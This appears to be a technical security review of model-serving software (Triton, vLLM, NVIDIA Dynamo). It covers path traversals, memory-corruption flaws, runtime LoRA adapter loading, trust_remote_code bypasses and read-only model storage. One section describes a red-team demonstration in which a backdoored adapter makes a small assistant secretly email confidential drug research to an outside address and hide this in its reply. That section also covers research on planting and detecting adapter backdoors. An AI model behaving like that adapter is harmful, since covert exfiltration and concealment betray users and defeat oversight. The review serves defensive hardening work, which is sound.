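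The documented exception applies to operators who compile Triton themselves. If they leave out the ordinary HTTP interface (`TRITON_ENABLE_HTTP`) but keep Vertex AI support, Vertex AI requests run with no restrictions. An operator might leave out the HTTP interface to expose less of the server, and would then lose a protection on the Vertex AI interface. NVIDIA's pre-built version includes all features, so the exception should not affect its users.

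Most servers outside the two clouds can avoid the problem by keeping both endpoints off. The SageMaker endpoint is off by default. The Vertex AI endpoint is off unless the environment variable `AIP_MODE` is `PREDICTION`, and an operator can set `--allow-vertex-ai` to false to be sure.

### Path traversals in the 2026 bulletins

Many of the other flaws that NVIDIA published in 2026 let an attacker crash the server. The March bulletin had three of these, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). The flaws more closely related to model control are mostly path traversals, the same kind of error as in 2023.

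OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24147* describes a path traversal flaw in Triton that lets an attacker who uploads a model configuration read information or crash the server. It affects all versions before 26.02. A 2023 fix had confined the load API to the model directory, but NVIDIA evidently had not checked every path a client could supply.

Another flaw is in a plugin for MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking and deploying models. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47487* (2026), a user could read, write or change files outside the repository by putting a path in the model name. The flaw's severity score is only 4.4. A deployment tool that handles model files itself, as this plugin does, can bypass a boundary that the server enforces.

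NVIDIA's bulletin of 18 August 2026 listed three more path traversals. *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026), from the South Korean security company AhnLab, gives code execution as a possible result of two of them, CVE-2026-47606 and CVE-2026-47630, and 26.06 as the fixed version. Both are absolute path traversals, in which the attacker gives a full path from the top of the file system instead of using "..". A filter that looks only for "..", like the one TorchServe added, would miss them.

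Unlike the 2023 record, these descriptions don't limit the flaws to EXPLICIT mode. They also give too little detail to show whether a server in NONE mode was safe, so its operator needs the updates as well. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) lists versions up to 26.06 as affected by further flaws, so 26.07 is the earliest release that could contain all the fixes.

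### Does NONE mode rule out remote code execution?

NONE mode limits which client requests Triton will carry out, but Triton still has to read each request before refusing it. In 2025 an employee of the security company Trail of Bits found two memory-corruption flaws in the code that reads requests. The company's *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* explains how they worked.

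Triton stores an incoming HTTP request in segments. To process the request, it put a list of these segments on the stack, a region of memory with a fixed maximum size that programs use for short-lived data. The request determined the length of the list, and Triton set no limit on it. A client could make Triton create a very large number of segments by sending a request in many small chunks, which HTTP allows.

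Each 6-byte chunk took up 16 bytes on the stack. A request of about 3 MB therefore needed about 8 MB of stack, the usual limit on Linux, and crashed the server.

The faulty code handled both load requests and ordinary inference requests, and Triton requires no authentication for most of these routes by default. A server in NONE mode, which rejects every load request, would still crash on an inference request of the right shape.

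The two flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, each scored 9.8, although the researcher showed only a crash. The researcher built a tool that tried many patterns of chunks and recorded the server's state after each crash. They gained some influence over the server's memory but found no way to run code.

Trail of Bits still considers remote code execution a realistic outcome, and points to another flaw, CVE-2025-23334, which Wiz disclosed. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* describes it as an information leak in which Triton reads memory past the end of the intended data. Such a leak doesn't run code by itself, but it can show an attacker where things are in memory, which they usually need to know before exploiting a second flaw that lets them write there.

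The evidence is stronger for crashes than for code execution, but it is enough to show that NONE mode doesn't rule out code execution. The mode stops attackers from simply asking the server to load a harmful model. They could still exploit a memory error without loading anything, but that takes much more skill and a server without the latest updates.

NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in release 25.07. For the two that Trail of Bits found, it moved the list off the stack and made the server return an error if there isn't enough memory. It also added tests to catch similar mistakes. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.05* later capped a request at 65,536 chunks, which at 16 bytes each would have taken up only 1 MB of stack in the old code.

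A related problem involved the Python backend, which exchanges data through shared memory, a region that several programs on one machine can read and write. According to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), an attacker who identified the region and got access to it could corrupt memory and crash the service. NVIDIA fixed this in release 25.08. Clients can also use shared memory to pass data to Triton without copying it over the network, but since release 26.04 the operator must enable this with `--allow-client-shm=true`. Operators who serve only remote clients don't need it.

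Crashes can also weaken NONE mode. An attacker who has copied `fraud-check` into a NONE server's repository has to wait for a restart before the script runs. If Kubernetes restarts the server automatically after a crash, an attacker who can crash it with a request can trigger that restart.

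## What does vLLM's runtime LoRA switch protect?

vLLM's runtime LoRA switch, `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`, protects a server only while it is off, which is the default. In that state nobody can add an adapter through the API after start-up. Once an operator turns it on, it does not limit who may load an adapter or where the adapter may come from. Those limits have to come from the API key, a proxy or the network, and the API key covers only part of the server.

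### The two settings

According to vLLM, the server offers its two adapter endpoints, `/v1/load_lora_adapter` and `/v1/unload_lora_adapter`, only if the operator has set both the switch and `--enable-lora`, a start-up option that turns on general adapter support.

| `--enable-lora` | Runtime switch | What the server allows |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | No loading through the adapter endpoints |
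| On | Off | Only the adapters that the operator names in the start command |
| On | On | Loading, replacing and unloading adapters while the server runs |

The setting in the middle row is enough for an operator whose adapters seldom change. The operator lists the adapters with `--lora-modules` when starting the server, and clients can use them without anyone enabling the load endpoint. Red Hat recommends this arrangement for production. The operator must restart the server to add a new adapter.

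An auditor looking for the switch in configuration files should search for the variable's name rather than a particular value, because vLLM's guide sets the variable to `True` and Red Hat's examples set it to `1`.

### How one request changes the answers

A client loads an adapter in one request and uses it in the next.

1. The client sends the load endpoint a name for the adapter and the path to its files.
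2. vLLM reads the files and reports success, or returns an error if it can't find or load them.
3. The new name appears in the server's public list of models, beside the base model.
4. Any client that puts this name in the `model` field of a chat request gets answers from the base model with the adapter applied.

The path can point to a directory on the server's own disk. According to AIBrix, it can also be the name of a Hugging Face repository, and vLLM then downloads the adapter while running. A caller who can't write to the server's disk can therefore publish an adapter on Hugging Face and have the server fetch it.

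An adapter loaded under a new name affects only people who request that name, which limits the damage. But if a load request sets the `load_inplace` option, vLLM replaces an existing adapter and keeps its name. Every application that already uses the name then gets answers from the new weights, with no change on its side. A caller could probably do much the same by unloading the old adapter and loading another under the same name.

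An operator can check for a replaced adapter in vLLM's list of models, where the `root` field gives the location of each adapter's files. If the field for a customer-service adapter changes to an unfamiliar directory, someone has replaced the adapter. The check fails if the attacker overwrites the files in the original directory and then reloads them.

A success message also doesn't prove that the adapter works. Some large models consist of many "expert" sub-networks, and adapters for them come in two file layouts. If the operator has allowed both layouts on one server, the caller states which one the adapter uses, and vLLM doesn't check this against the files. If the caller names the wrong layout, the adapter loads without an error, but the model gives nonsense answers.

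### What a malicious adapter did on a vLLM server

Red Hat showed the danger with an adapter from earlier work by David Kaplan of Origin, a security company that publishes its code as originsec. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) wanted to find out how hard it is to make a harmless open model act against its user when a particular subject comes up.

Kaplan started from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and imagined it as an assistant in a pharmaceutical laboratory with tools for sending email, searching and saving notes. The training examples taught it to react to confidential drug research, such as compound codes and laboratory measurements. It was to reason privately about the theft, email the data to an outside address, and then write an ordinary reply that did not mention the email. The address was in the adapter's weights, so no user typed it.

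Red Hat counts 270 training examples, while Kaplan gives the total as about 200. By Red Hat's count, 130 examples taught the theft and 140 were harmless: 55 general questions about pharmacology, 45 legitimate emails to colleagues, and 40 notes or bits of small talk. The harmless examples kept the assistant useful, since an assistant that refused to send email, or sent every message to a stranger, would soon attract attention. Training took about six minutes on an ordinary desktop graphics card.

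In September 2026, Red Hat loaded the adapter into vLLM 0.25.1 through the runtime endpoint and tried four prompts. Two were controls: a request to email a colleague and a question about public information. The other two contained invented confidential data. The base model sent nothing to the outside address for any of the four prompts. With the adapter, the model handled both controls normally but tried to send out the confidential data in the other two cases. Red Hat then unloaded the adapter, which left only the base model on the server.

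The demonstration shows that vLLM will load such an adapter and that the adapter can behave selectively. Four prompts are far too few to tell how often it would miss its trigger or activate by mistake. Kaplan describes the model as deliberately weak and warns readers who try it to expect mixed results. The email tool was a stand-in that sent nothing, so the test did not include a mail filter or firewall that might have stopped a real message. The attack also needs an assistant with a tool that can send data out and an interface that hides the model's reasoning.

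The visible reply was less convincing than either account suggests. When asked to help write a section on a compound's stability, the base model produced a template, while the model with the adapter produced three short notes headed as a team summary. A user who wanted a draft might well have complained about the quality, but probably wouldn't have suspected theft.

Red Hat also describes an attacker who loads an adapter, sends it a chat request and then unloads it. Red Hat says this leaves no lasting trace, but log entries for the load and unload requests would remain if the operator keeps them. The chat request names the new adapter. To affect a victim's application, the attacker would still need the application to request that name, or would have to replace an adapter the application already uses. Red Hat's example also loads the adapter from a file in the server's temporary directory,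 so someone must first have put the file there.

Both companies sell products that address the problem they describe. Origin's product monitors what AI agents do on a user's machine, and Red Hat's products control what runs on a cluster. But academic work supports the basic claim. *LoRATK* reports that an attacker can train one backdoored adapter and merge it with many useful ones without further training, and that each merged adapter keeps both the useful skill and the hidden behaviour. So an adapter that performs its advertised task well may still be malicious.

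Red Hat's further claim that nobody can find such a backdoor by scanning the adapter file is too strong as a general rule. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in adapters for a small model that classifies prompt-injection attacks, and could detect them from the model's behaviour and from statistics on the weights. Lelle's trigger was a reference to an RFC, a type of numbered internet standards document, and a model trained on one such reference reacted to any of them. Kaplan's trigger was a whole subject expressed in ordinary words, and it is unclear whether the same statistics would reveal it. Scanning may catch some bad adapters, but a clean result isn't enough to make adapters from untrusted sources safe to accept.

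### Resolver plugins load adapters on demand

vLLM's optional resolver plugins can load an adapter when a chat request names it, without a call to the load endpoint. The adapter then stays available for later requests.

vLLM comes with two resolvers, and both obey the runtime switch. One searches a local directory that the operator chooses with `VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_CACHE_DIR`. The other downloads from Hugging Face, but only from repositories that the operator lists in `VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_HF_REPO_LIST`. The operator also has to name the resolver in `VLLM_PLUGINS`, so turning on the switch does not activate either of them.

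The repository list is the closest thing vLLM has to an allowlist for adapters. It restricts the source to repositories the operator has chosen, which the load endpoint does not do. However, it does not fix the version of their contents, so whoever controls a listed repository may be able to change what the server downloads next. The vLLM project calls remote downloads insecure and unsuitable for production.

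The list also doesn't protect the load endpoint. The resolver needs the runtime switch, and on a server with adapter support the switch opens that endpoint too. Even if an operator approves only three repositories, anyone who can call the load endpoint can still load other adapters. To close this gap, the operator can block the load and unload paths with a proxy. Chat requests will still trigger the resolver.

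Developers can write their own resolvers, and vLLM's guide includes an example that fetches adapters from Amazon S3. The example inserts the name from the client's request into both the storage address and the path of the local copy without checking it. A name containing parts of a file path might therefore place the download outside its intended directory, the same type of error that TorchServe and Triton had. A developer who adapts the example should accept only simple names or names from a fixed list. The guide requires the runtime switch for loading adapters through any plugin, so a custom resolver needs it too.

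### Who may load an adapter once the switch is on?

Anyone who can reach the server's port can load an adapter, unless the operator has set an API key, in which case anyone with the key can.

vLLM does not distinguish a key for chatting from a key for managing adapters. In vLLM's source code, the check compares the key in a request with a list of valid keys and lets the request through if any of them matches. An operator can give each application its own key, but all of them carry the same rights. A chatbot that only needs to ask questions therefore holds a credential that can also replace the adapter behind its answers. TorchServe's separate management key and Triton's secrets for chosen parts of the API both avoid this.

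Two other vLLM settings limit adapters to save memory and improve speed, but they don't add protection. `--max-lora-rank` limits the size of an adapter's weight matrices, and `--lora-target-modules` limits the parts of the model that adapters may change. Kaplan's adapter has a rank of 16, so it fits within the limit of 64 that vLLM uses in its own example.

Network rules based on port numbers also can't separate chat requests from adapter requests, because both use the same port. Red Hat's sample rule allows only the company's gateway to reach the vLLM port. This blocks other programs in the cluster, but the gateway can still pass on a user's load request unless it filters by path. A proxy that forwards everything under `/v1` would pass on such a request. vLLM recommends a proxy that permits only the endpoints users need, such as `/v1/chat/completions`.

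### The API key covers only some paths

vLLM checks the key only on requests whose path begins with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. The load and unload endpoints begin with `/v1`, so the key does cover them. Many others on the same port need no key even when the operator has set one.

One of these is `/invocations`, which exists for compatibility with Amazon SageMaker and gives access to the same inference functions as the protected endpoints. Resolvers act on inference requests, so a caller without a key could probably also make a resolver load an adapter by naming it in a request to `/invocations`. The caller could choose only adapters that the resolver can find. Still, an operator who relies on the key to control who can trigger loading should block this path.

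The security page for version 0.26.0 contradicts itself about another path, `/inference/v1/generate`. It lists the path among the endpoints that require the key, but later describes it as a way to run the model without the key. The first statement is almost certainly correct, because the path begins with a protected prefix. The current version of the page still lists the path as protected and no longer lists it as a way around the key.

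For a long time, attackers could also bypass the key on the protected paths. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes an authentication bypass, with a severity score of 9.1, that affected every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. The security firm X41 found it while auditing source code. The key check took the request's path from an address that a library had rebuilt partly from the Host header, a field where the client names the server it wants, while the rest of the server used the path in the request itself. According to Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the project's advisory, an attacker could put special characters in that header so that the key was checked against a different path from the one the server followed.

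Servers behind a proxy that follows the HTTP standard, such as nginx, were not affected. The score is based on the assumption that the flaw exposed data and could interrupt the service but did not let an attacker alter anything. That fits a server with the runtime switch off. With the switch on, the load endpoint was behind the same faulty check, so an attacker without a key could presumably have changed the model's answers as well. An operator who ran an older version directly on a network with the switch on has reason to check the logs for unexplained load requests.

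### When does `/update_weights` exist?

The LoRA switch has no effect on `/update_weights`, the endpoint that can change the model's weights without a key. The security page for vLLM 0.26.0 lists this endpoint under "operational control" endpoints, which it says are available whenever the server can generate text. Almost every language-model server can do that, so the page implies that almost all of them are exposed.

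An ordinary server does not have this endpoint. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) states that the HTTP endpoints for transferring weights require developer mode, which an operator turns on with `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`. The current edition of vLLM's *Weight Transfer* gives the same condition. In vLLM's source code, the function that adds these endpoints to the server stops immediately unless developer mode is on. Since the condition appears in both the May 2026 announcement and the current documentation, it very probably applies to 0.26.0 too.

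In reinforcement learning, one program trains the model while vLLM generates sample answers from it, and the trainer must regularly copy its latest weights to the vLLM server. The trainer opens a channel, announces an update, sends the weights and finishes the update. In the usual method for separate graphics processors, the trainer and the server's workers first join a shared communication group.

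An attacker would have to take the trainer's place in this exchange, on a server the operator has set up for it, which is harder than sending one adapter request. Even a failed attempt could do damage, because it leaves the model partly reloaded while the server still passes its health check.

Developer mode exposes an even more dangerous endpoint, `/collective_rpc`, which lets a caller run arbitrary internal engine methods, also without a key. An auditor who finds developer mode on in production should treat that as the main problem, whether the LoRA switch is on or off.

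The developer-mode rule applies to HTTP. vLLM also has an optional gRPC service, which starts only if the operator sets `--grpc-port`. In 0.26.0, the documented service could only generate text, so an operator who upgrades from that version with the port already open may expose weight updates for the first time.

### How the warning changed

vLLM has warned against the runtime switch since version 0.6.1, but its advice has become stricter and more specific. The first version of the warning, in vLLM's *Using LoRA adapters*, called the feature risky in production "as user may participate model adapter management". This identified the main problem, that ordinary users could manage adapters, but did not tell operators how to prevent it. The server also wrote a warning to its log when the switch was on. The text was the same in version 0.6.6.

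The current guide says not to use the feature in production except in "an isolated, fully trusted environment". The security page is slightly more permissive. It advises against the switch on servers that untrusted clients can reach, and says operators who must use it should restrict both endpoints to trusted administrators through a proxy or network rules. A warning in the source code, quoted by Red Hat, is stricter than both and reserves the switch for local development.

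These statements lead to different decisions about a common setup, a cluster where a management program loads adapters for the company. The message in the source code rules this out, while the security page allows it if only the management program can reach the load endpoint. The security page is the most useful of the three because it specifies what the operator should restrict, and because some deployment tools need the switch on.

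### Published flaws in adapter loading

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published flaw that lets a client load an adapter while the switch is off or lets a resolver read outside its permitted directory. TorchServe's allowlist and Triton's load API have worse records, though possibly in part because researchers have paid little attention to vLLM's code for loading adapters.

The one published flaw listed as affecting vLLM's LoRA code could slow a server down but not change its answers. NVD's *CVE-2025-71379 Detail* describes regular expressions that take extremely long to process certain inputs, so an attacker can overload the server's processor. One of the affected files belongs to the LoRA code, and the others handle chat requests and tool calls. The flaw affects versions from 0.6.3 until the fix in 0.9.0.

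Adapters saved as pickle files can carry code. In 2025 vLLM's developers fixed a flaw in how the server read pickle files. The fix makes PyTorch load only weights, but Miggo points out that it does not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. It is unclear whether the flaw extended to adapters. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by updating PyTorch and accepting adapters only in the safetensors format. The LoRA switch does not replace vLLM's separate flag for model-supplied Python code.

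### Dynamo puts adapter loading on another port

In NVIDIA's Dynamo, which can run vLLM as one of its engines, `DYN_LORA_ENABLED` turns on adapter support, and a separate switch, `DYN_SYSTEM_ENABLED`, opens the API that loads and unloads adapters on each worker. Both are off by default.

This resembles vLLM's pair of settings, but Dynamo's load API has its own port, which the operator chooses with `DYN_SYSTEM_PORT`. Users send chat requests to a different program, the frontend. A firewall rule can therefore block users from loading adapters without inspecting each request's path. NVIDIA tells operators to keep the system port on a trusted administrative network.

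The separation controls who can load an adapter but barely restricts where the adapter comes from. A load request can point to the local disk, S3 or Hugging Face. Dynamo uses the worker's cloud credentials to read from S3, so the permissions on those credentials limit which private storage it can read.

On Kubernetes, an administrator can instead describe the adapter in a `DynamoModel` resource, and Dynamo then calls the load API on every matching worker. Anyone with permission to create such a resource can load an adapter without reaching the system port directly, so the operator has to restrict that permission as well as the port.

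The system port can carry more than adapter requests. NVIDIA's guide to reinforcement learning uses the same worker server to pause generation and update the model's weights. An operator who opens the port to a tool that only loads adapters may also give that tool access to the base model.

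## Does vLLM's flag against model-supplied code hold?

vLLM's `--trust-remote-code` flag is off by default, and while it is off, the server should not run any Python files that come with a model. Four flaws published between December 2025 and September 2026 let such files run even when the operator had explicitly set the flag to false. Version 0.28.0 is the first release that fixes all four.

### What the flag controls

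An `auto_map` entry in a model's `config.json` links parts of the model to Python classes that the model's developer wrote. A function in Hugging Face's Transformers library, `get_class_from_dynamic_module`, finds the file containing the class and imports it. Importing a Python file runs it, so harmful code in the file can run before the server uses the class.

The Python file doesn't have to be in the same repository as the weights. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* describes an attacker who publishes a harmless-looking repository whose `auto_map` entry points to a separate, malicious one. An operator could therefore read every file in the first repository without finding any code.

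The flag lets vLLM run any Python code that a model's configuration names, so an operator who turns it on is trusting that code. With it off, an operator should be able to try a stranger's model and risk only bad answers.

### Why it matters when only the operator chooses the model

The flag matters even when the operator chooses every model, because the operator usually chooses only a name or a path, and other people control the files behind it. The publisher of a Hugging Face repository can change it after the operator has reviewed it, and so can anyone who takes over the publisher's account. If the model is in a shared directory, any colleague with write access can add an `auto_map` entry.

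OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the advisory for one of the four flaws, states that an attacker needs influence over the model's repository or path but no access to the API. The code runs during start-up, so an API key, a private port and the runtime LoRA switch do not stop it.

Limiting outgoing traffic helps more. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* advises operators to load only trusted models and to block access to untrusted Hugging Face repositories. A server that can't reach Hugging Face can't fetch code from a second repository there, but it could still run a Python file saved beside the weights on its own disk.

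The severity scores for CVE-2026-22807 differ partly because of different assumptions about the operator's role. OSV scores it 8.8 out of 10, assuming that someone has to act, for example by loading the model. The vulnerability-tracking site vuln.today lists it at 9.8, which is possible only if no one has to act. The lower score fits the attack better. Attackers need to get a particular model onto the server, which may also explain why forecasts of exploitation are so low. Vuln.today reports an estimated likelihood of 0.06% for this flaw, and CVELogic's *vLLM's hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in NemotronVL and KimiK25 bypasses user security opt-out* (2026) gives 0.03% for CVE-2026-27893.

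### The four bypasses

| Flaw | Published | Where vLLM ignored the flag | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | December 2025 | Loading the configuration | Before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | January 2026 | Choosing the class that runs the model | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 (also CVE-2026-4944) | March 2026 | Loading parts of two image-capable models | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
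| CVE-2026-90553 | September 2026 | Loading the processor for one image-capable model | Before 0.28.0 | 0.28.0 |

CVE-2025-66448 was a flaw in the vLLM code that reads a model's configuration. vLLM has a configuration class for Nemotron Nano VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, this class looked up the `auto_map` entry, fetched the Python code named there and immediately created an object from it, regardless of the flag's setting. Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448* reports that NVD scored the flaw 8.8, while GitHub, which issued the CVE, scored it 7.1.

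The flaw probably affected even operators who did not mean to serve a Nemotron model. vLLM also reads the model type from the configuration file, which the attacker writes, so the attacker could presumably have set the type that led to the faulty class in a repository with any name.

CVE-2026-22807 was in the next stage, where vLLM chooses the class that runs the model. The code in `registry.py` imported the files named in every `auto_map` entry in the configuration without checking the flag. The error was broader because it didn't depend on one model family.

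An operator who had upgraded to 0.11.1 in December to fix the configuration flaw was still exposed to this one. Upgrading to 0.14.0 in January fixed it but left CVE-2026-27893, which was in the files for two models, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5.

NemotronVL and Kimi both combine a language model with components for handling images. According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), NemotronVL's file hardcoded `trust_remote_code` as true when loading the vision component, and Kimi's file did the same for the image processor. The operator's setting therefore had no effect on those calls.

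The advisory doesn't say why the developers did this. They may have wanted the models to work without extra settings, since a component that needs its own Python code won't load with the flag off. The recommended fix was to use the operator's setting in both places and show a clear error if a component needs code that the operator hasn't allowed.

CVE-2026-90553 is the same problem in another model's files. According to Vuln.today, a loader for LlavaOnevision2's processor, which prepares the model's input, ran code from the model's repository even with the flag set to false. The record doesn't list the first affected version, so it is unclear which older releases contain the faulty loader. The site lists no public exploit.

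Operators could easily have missed this fourth flaw. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* listed the other three in November 2026 but had no entry for LlavaOnevision2. An operator who relied on that list could have stopped upgrading at 0.18.0, believing that the flag now worked.

### One flaw with two CVE numbers

CVE-2026-4944 describes the same error as CVE-2026-27893, so a count of vLLM's failures should include only one of them. NVD's *CVE-2026-4944 Detail* names the same two files and the same hardcoded value, and attributes the flaw to an incomplete fix for the two earlier ones.

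GitHub and huntr, a platform where researchers report flaws in AI software, each assigned a CVE number. Vulners' *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) dates a report on huntr to 20 February 2026. GitHub reserved CVE-2026-27893 on 24 February and published it on 26 March, according to MITRE's *vLLM's hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in NemotronVL and KimiK25 bypasses user security opt-out* (2026). Huntr reserved its own number on 26 March and published it on 28 May, according to Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026).

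The duplicate can mislead operators as well as researchers, because its description mentions only version 0.14.1 and no fixed release. An operator running 0.18.0 could mistake it for a new, unfixed flaw, and one running 0.16.0 could wrongly conclude that it doesn't affect them.

### Why each fix missed the next flaw

vLLM has no single point through which all model-supplied code has to pass. Many parts of the program load components, and the code in each part has to apply the flag correctly.

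Developers can fail to enforce the flag in at least two ways. They can skip checking it before they call the Transformers function that imports a file, which caused CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807. They can also pass the wrong value of `trust_remote_code` to one of the library's higher-level functions, which caused CVE-2026-27893.

Each fix corrected the reported code. According to OSV, the fixes for the configuration and model-selection flaws were both in place when researchers found the hardcoded values in the two model files. Those fixes worked, but the model files loaded their components through a different code path.

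A search of the source code for `trust_remote_code=True` would have found both of those files, but not the two earlier flaws, where the check was missing. A stronger test would turn the flag off, load a harmless model with its own Python file for every model design that vLLM supports, and fail if any of those files ran. vLLM could also block the function that imports the code whenever the flag is off. That would probably have stopped the first three bypasses, because the higher-level functions call it to import code.

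There appears to be no published central check or test of this kind. If the project adopted one after March, it evidently didn't cover LlavaOnevision2. Developers can forget the flag each time they add a model design with its own loading code.

vLLM's developers have made similar mistakes with other protections. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a processor for another model, MiMoV2Omni, that fetched images and audio from addresses supplied by users. It skipped the address checks that the developers had added to vLLM's shared media loader after three earlier advisories. In another case, they added a time limit for processing regular expressions to two of the available backends but left out a third. More flaws in the trust flag are therefore likely unless the developers move the check to one place.

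### What the flag does not cover

A model can cause harm through files the flag was never meant to control. For example, the flag doesn't make pickled weights safe, because a pickle can run code without an `auto_map` entry.

`config.json` can also name an activation function, a mathematical step inside the model, for vLLM to load. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) reports that vLLM's only control over which function the file could name was an `assert` statement. Python removes these statements in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run code of its author's choice on a server started that way. This flaw, CVE-2026-41523, uses a route that the trust flag does not cover, so it is not a bypass of the flag. Its severity score is 7.5 because the attack depends on this unusual way of starting the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* lists versions before 0.22.0 as affected.

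Models also come with chat templates, small programs in the Jinja2 language that arrange a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM runs them in a sandbox, but according to vuln.today, versions 0.19.0 to 0.31.x set no time limit on them. A template from the model's repository could therefore run forever and stop a server from answering any chat requests until someone restarted it. The sandbox prevented the template from running commands, and the damage was limited to loss of service. The developers fixed this in version 0.32.0.

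### When the operator turns the flag on

Some models won't load without their own code, so operators sometimes have to turn the flag on. Until version 0.31.0, turning it on could also give people who send requests some control over which code the server ran.

According to Vuln.today, the flaw (CVE-2026-114053) affects vLLM versions 0.7.3 to 0.30.x. A client could send a request to `/tokenize`, which needs no API key, and choose which revision of the model repository's processor code vLLM would import. The operator might have reviewed the current version of the code, but a client could still select a different one.

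The attack worked only if the flag was on and the attacker controlled a revision in the repository that the server was using. Unlike the four bypasses, this flaw involved the API, so restricting access to `/tokenize` would have helped.

vLLM has also had flaws in which it ignored an operator's instruction to use one fixed revision of a repository. Vuln.today notes that some threat feeds label one of these, CVE-2026-100653, as remote code execution, although its advisory expressly says that it is neither that nor a bypass of the trust flag.

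## Does a read-only model repository stop new code from loading?

A read-only model repository stops the model server from changing its model files. Anyone else who can write to the underlying storage can still change them, and code can also arrive in a load request or through a writable directory elsewhere. Read-only access helps most after an attacker has taken over the server, because it blocks an obvious place to leave code that will run again after a restart.

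### Who can still write

Mounting makes a disk, network share or directory available to a program at a chosen path. If the mount is read-only, the operating system stops the program from creating, changing or deleting files there. The limit applies only to that mount, so another program with a writable mount of the same storage can still change the files, and the server will read the new contents.

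An operator therefore has to manage permissions for the server, the deployment pipeline and the storage owner. The server only needs to read models, and a read-only mount limits it to that but doesn't restrict the other two. The deployment pipeline, meaning the tools that publish approved models, has to write them, but it can use an account whose credentials the server doesn't have. The storage owner, such as the administrator of a cloud bucket, can change any file and give write access to others.

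In practice these roles often overlap. Red Hat's *Storing models* tells users of its AI platform to deploy a model by selecting the storage volume attached to their workbench, where they develop models. This avoids copying the model, but any code running in the workbench, including a package installed as an experiment, can then probably change the files the live service uses. Copying finished models to a separate volume prevents this.

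KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with a saved model on PVC* similarly uses one volume for both uploading and serving a model. A PVC, or persistent volume claim, is a request for Kubernetes storage that outlasts the program using it. The user fills the volume from a temporary pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together), deletes the pod, and then starts the model server on the same volume. Anyone allowed to create pods in that part of the cluster could later write to the volume in the same way, even if KServe mounts it read-only for the server.

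Triton can also read a bucket directly, without a mount. In that case, the equivalent control is a storage credential with read-only access.

### Settings that leave the mount writable

Operators can easily set "read-only" in a place where it has no effect. *Read-Only Persistent Volumes on vSAN File Services* describes expecting the access mode in a PVC to make a volume read-only, then finding that the setting in the pod controls this. In Red Hat's *Read-only Azure-File mount in OpenShift Container Platform 4 is still writeable*, users marked an Azure file share as read-only in the volume definition but could still create files from inside the pod.

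According to Kubernetes (2024), a read-only mount does not make other storage mounted beneath it read-only. If `/mnt` is read-only but a writable network share is mounted at `/mnt/my-nfs-server`, a program can still write to the share. Kubernetes 1.30 added an option, `recursiveReadOnly`, that makes everything below the path read-only as well.

NVIDIA's sample Docker command for a least-privilege Triton server mounts the repository without the read-only option. The command runs Triton as a non-root user with ID 1000, but many Linux systems assign that ID to the first regular account. If that account owns the model directory on the host, Triton can write to it. Adding `:ro` to the end of the mount argument prevents this.

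The simplest way to check that the repository is read-only to the server is to try to create a file in it, and in any storage mounted below it, from inside the server's container.

### When an attacker controls the server

Even with a read-only mount, an attacker who has exploited a memory error in Triton to run commands as the server can read the models, see users' requests and use any credentials the process holds.

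The read-only mount does make it harder for an attacker's changes to survive a restart. When Kubernetes restarts a container, it discards changes to the container's own files but keeps changes to mounted volumes. If the repository were writable, the attacker could add a few lines to a model's Python script, and Triton would run them every time it loaded the model, even after the operator had fixed the original flaw. Other servers that use the same volume would run them too.

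This protection matters more for a PVC than for a pod's temporary directory. A PVC outlasts the pod, so a changed file there could stay for months. A model downloaded into the temporary directory disappears with the pod, and the replacement pod downloads a fresh copy. If that directory were writable, a changed file would survive a server crash but not the pod's replacement.

If the server holds a credential with write access to the bucket, the attacker can upload an altered model over the network without using the mount, and the next pod will download it.

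### When someone changes the bucket behind a polling server

A read-only mount does not protect a Triton server in POLL mode if someone changes the underlying storage, because the server only needs read access to load the new files. NONE mode only delays the change until a restart, so the operator also has to restrict who can write to the storage.

Copying the bucket when the pod starts has an effect similar to NONE mode, because Triton then polls the local copy, which does not change when the bucket does. But Kubernetes starts new pods as traffic grows, and each one downloads the bucket's current contents. After a malicious upload, some pods could be running the approved model while others run the attacker's.

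Packaging the model as a container image lets an operator fix its exact contents. Kubernetes can mount such an image as a volume, a feature that became stable in version 1.36, according to DevOpsCube's *How to Mount OCI Image as Volume in Kubernetes Pods*. Kubernetes always mounts these volumes read-only, but it looks up the image again whenever it recreates the pod, so a tag such as `:latest` can bring in new content (Kubernetes, 2024). An operator can prevent this by specifying the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents, instead of a tag.

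Kubernetes also marks files in these volumes as non-executable. This blocks programs stored there from launching directly, but it does little against the Python scripts and pickle files that usually come with models. The server is already running Python, which only needs to read those files.

### When the load request contains the model

A read-only mount does not restrict the model files that a caller can send inside a load request in EXPLICIT mode.

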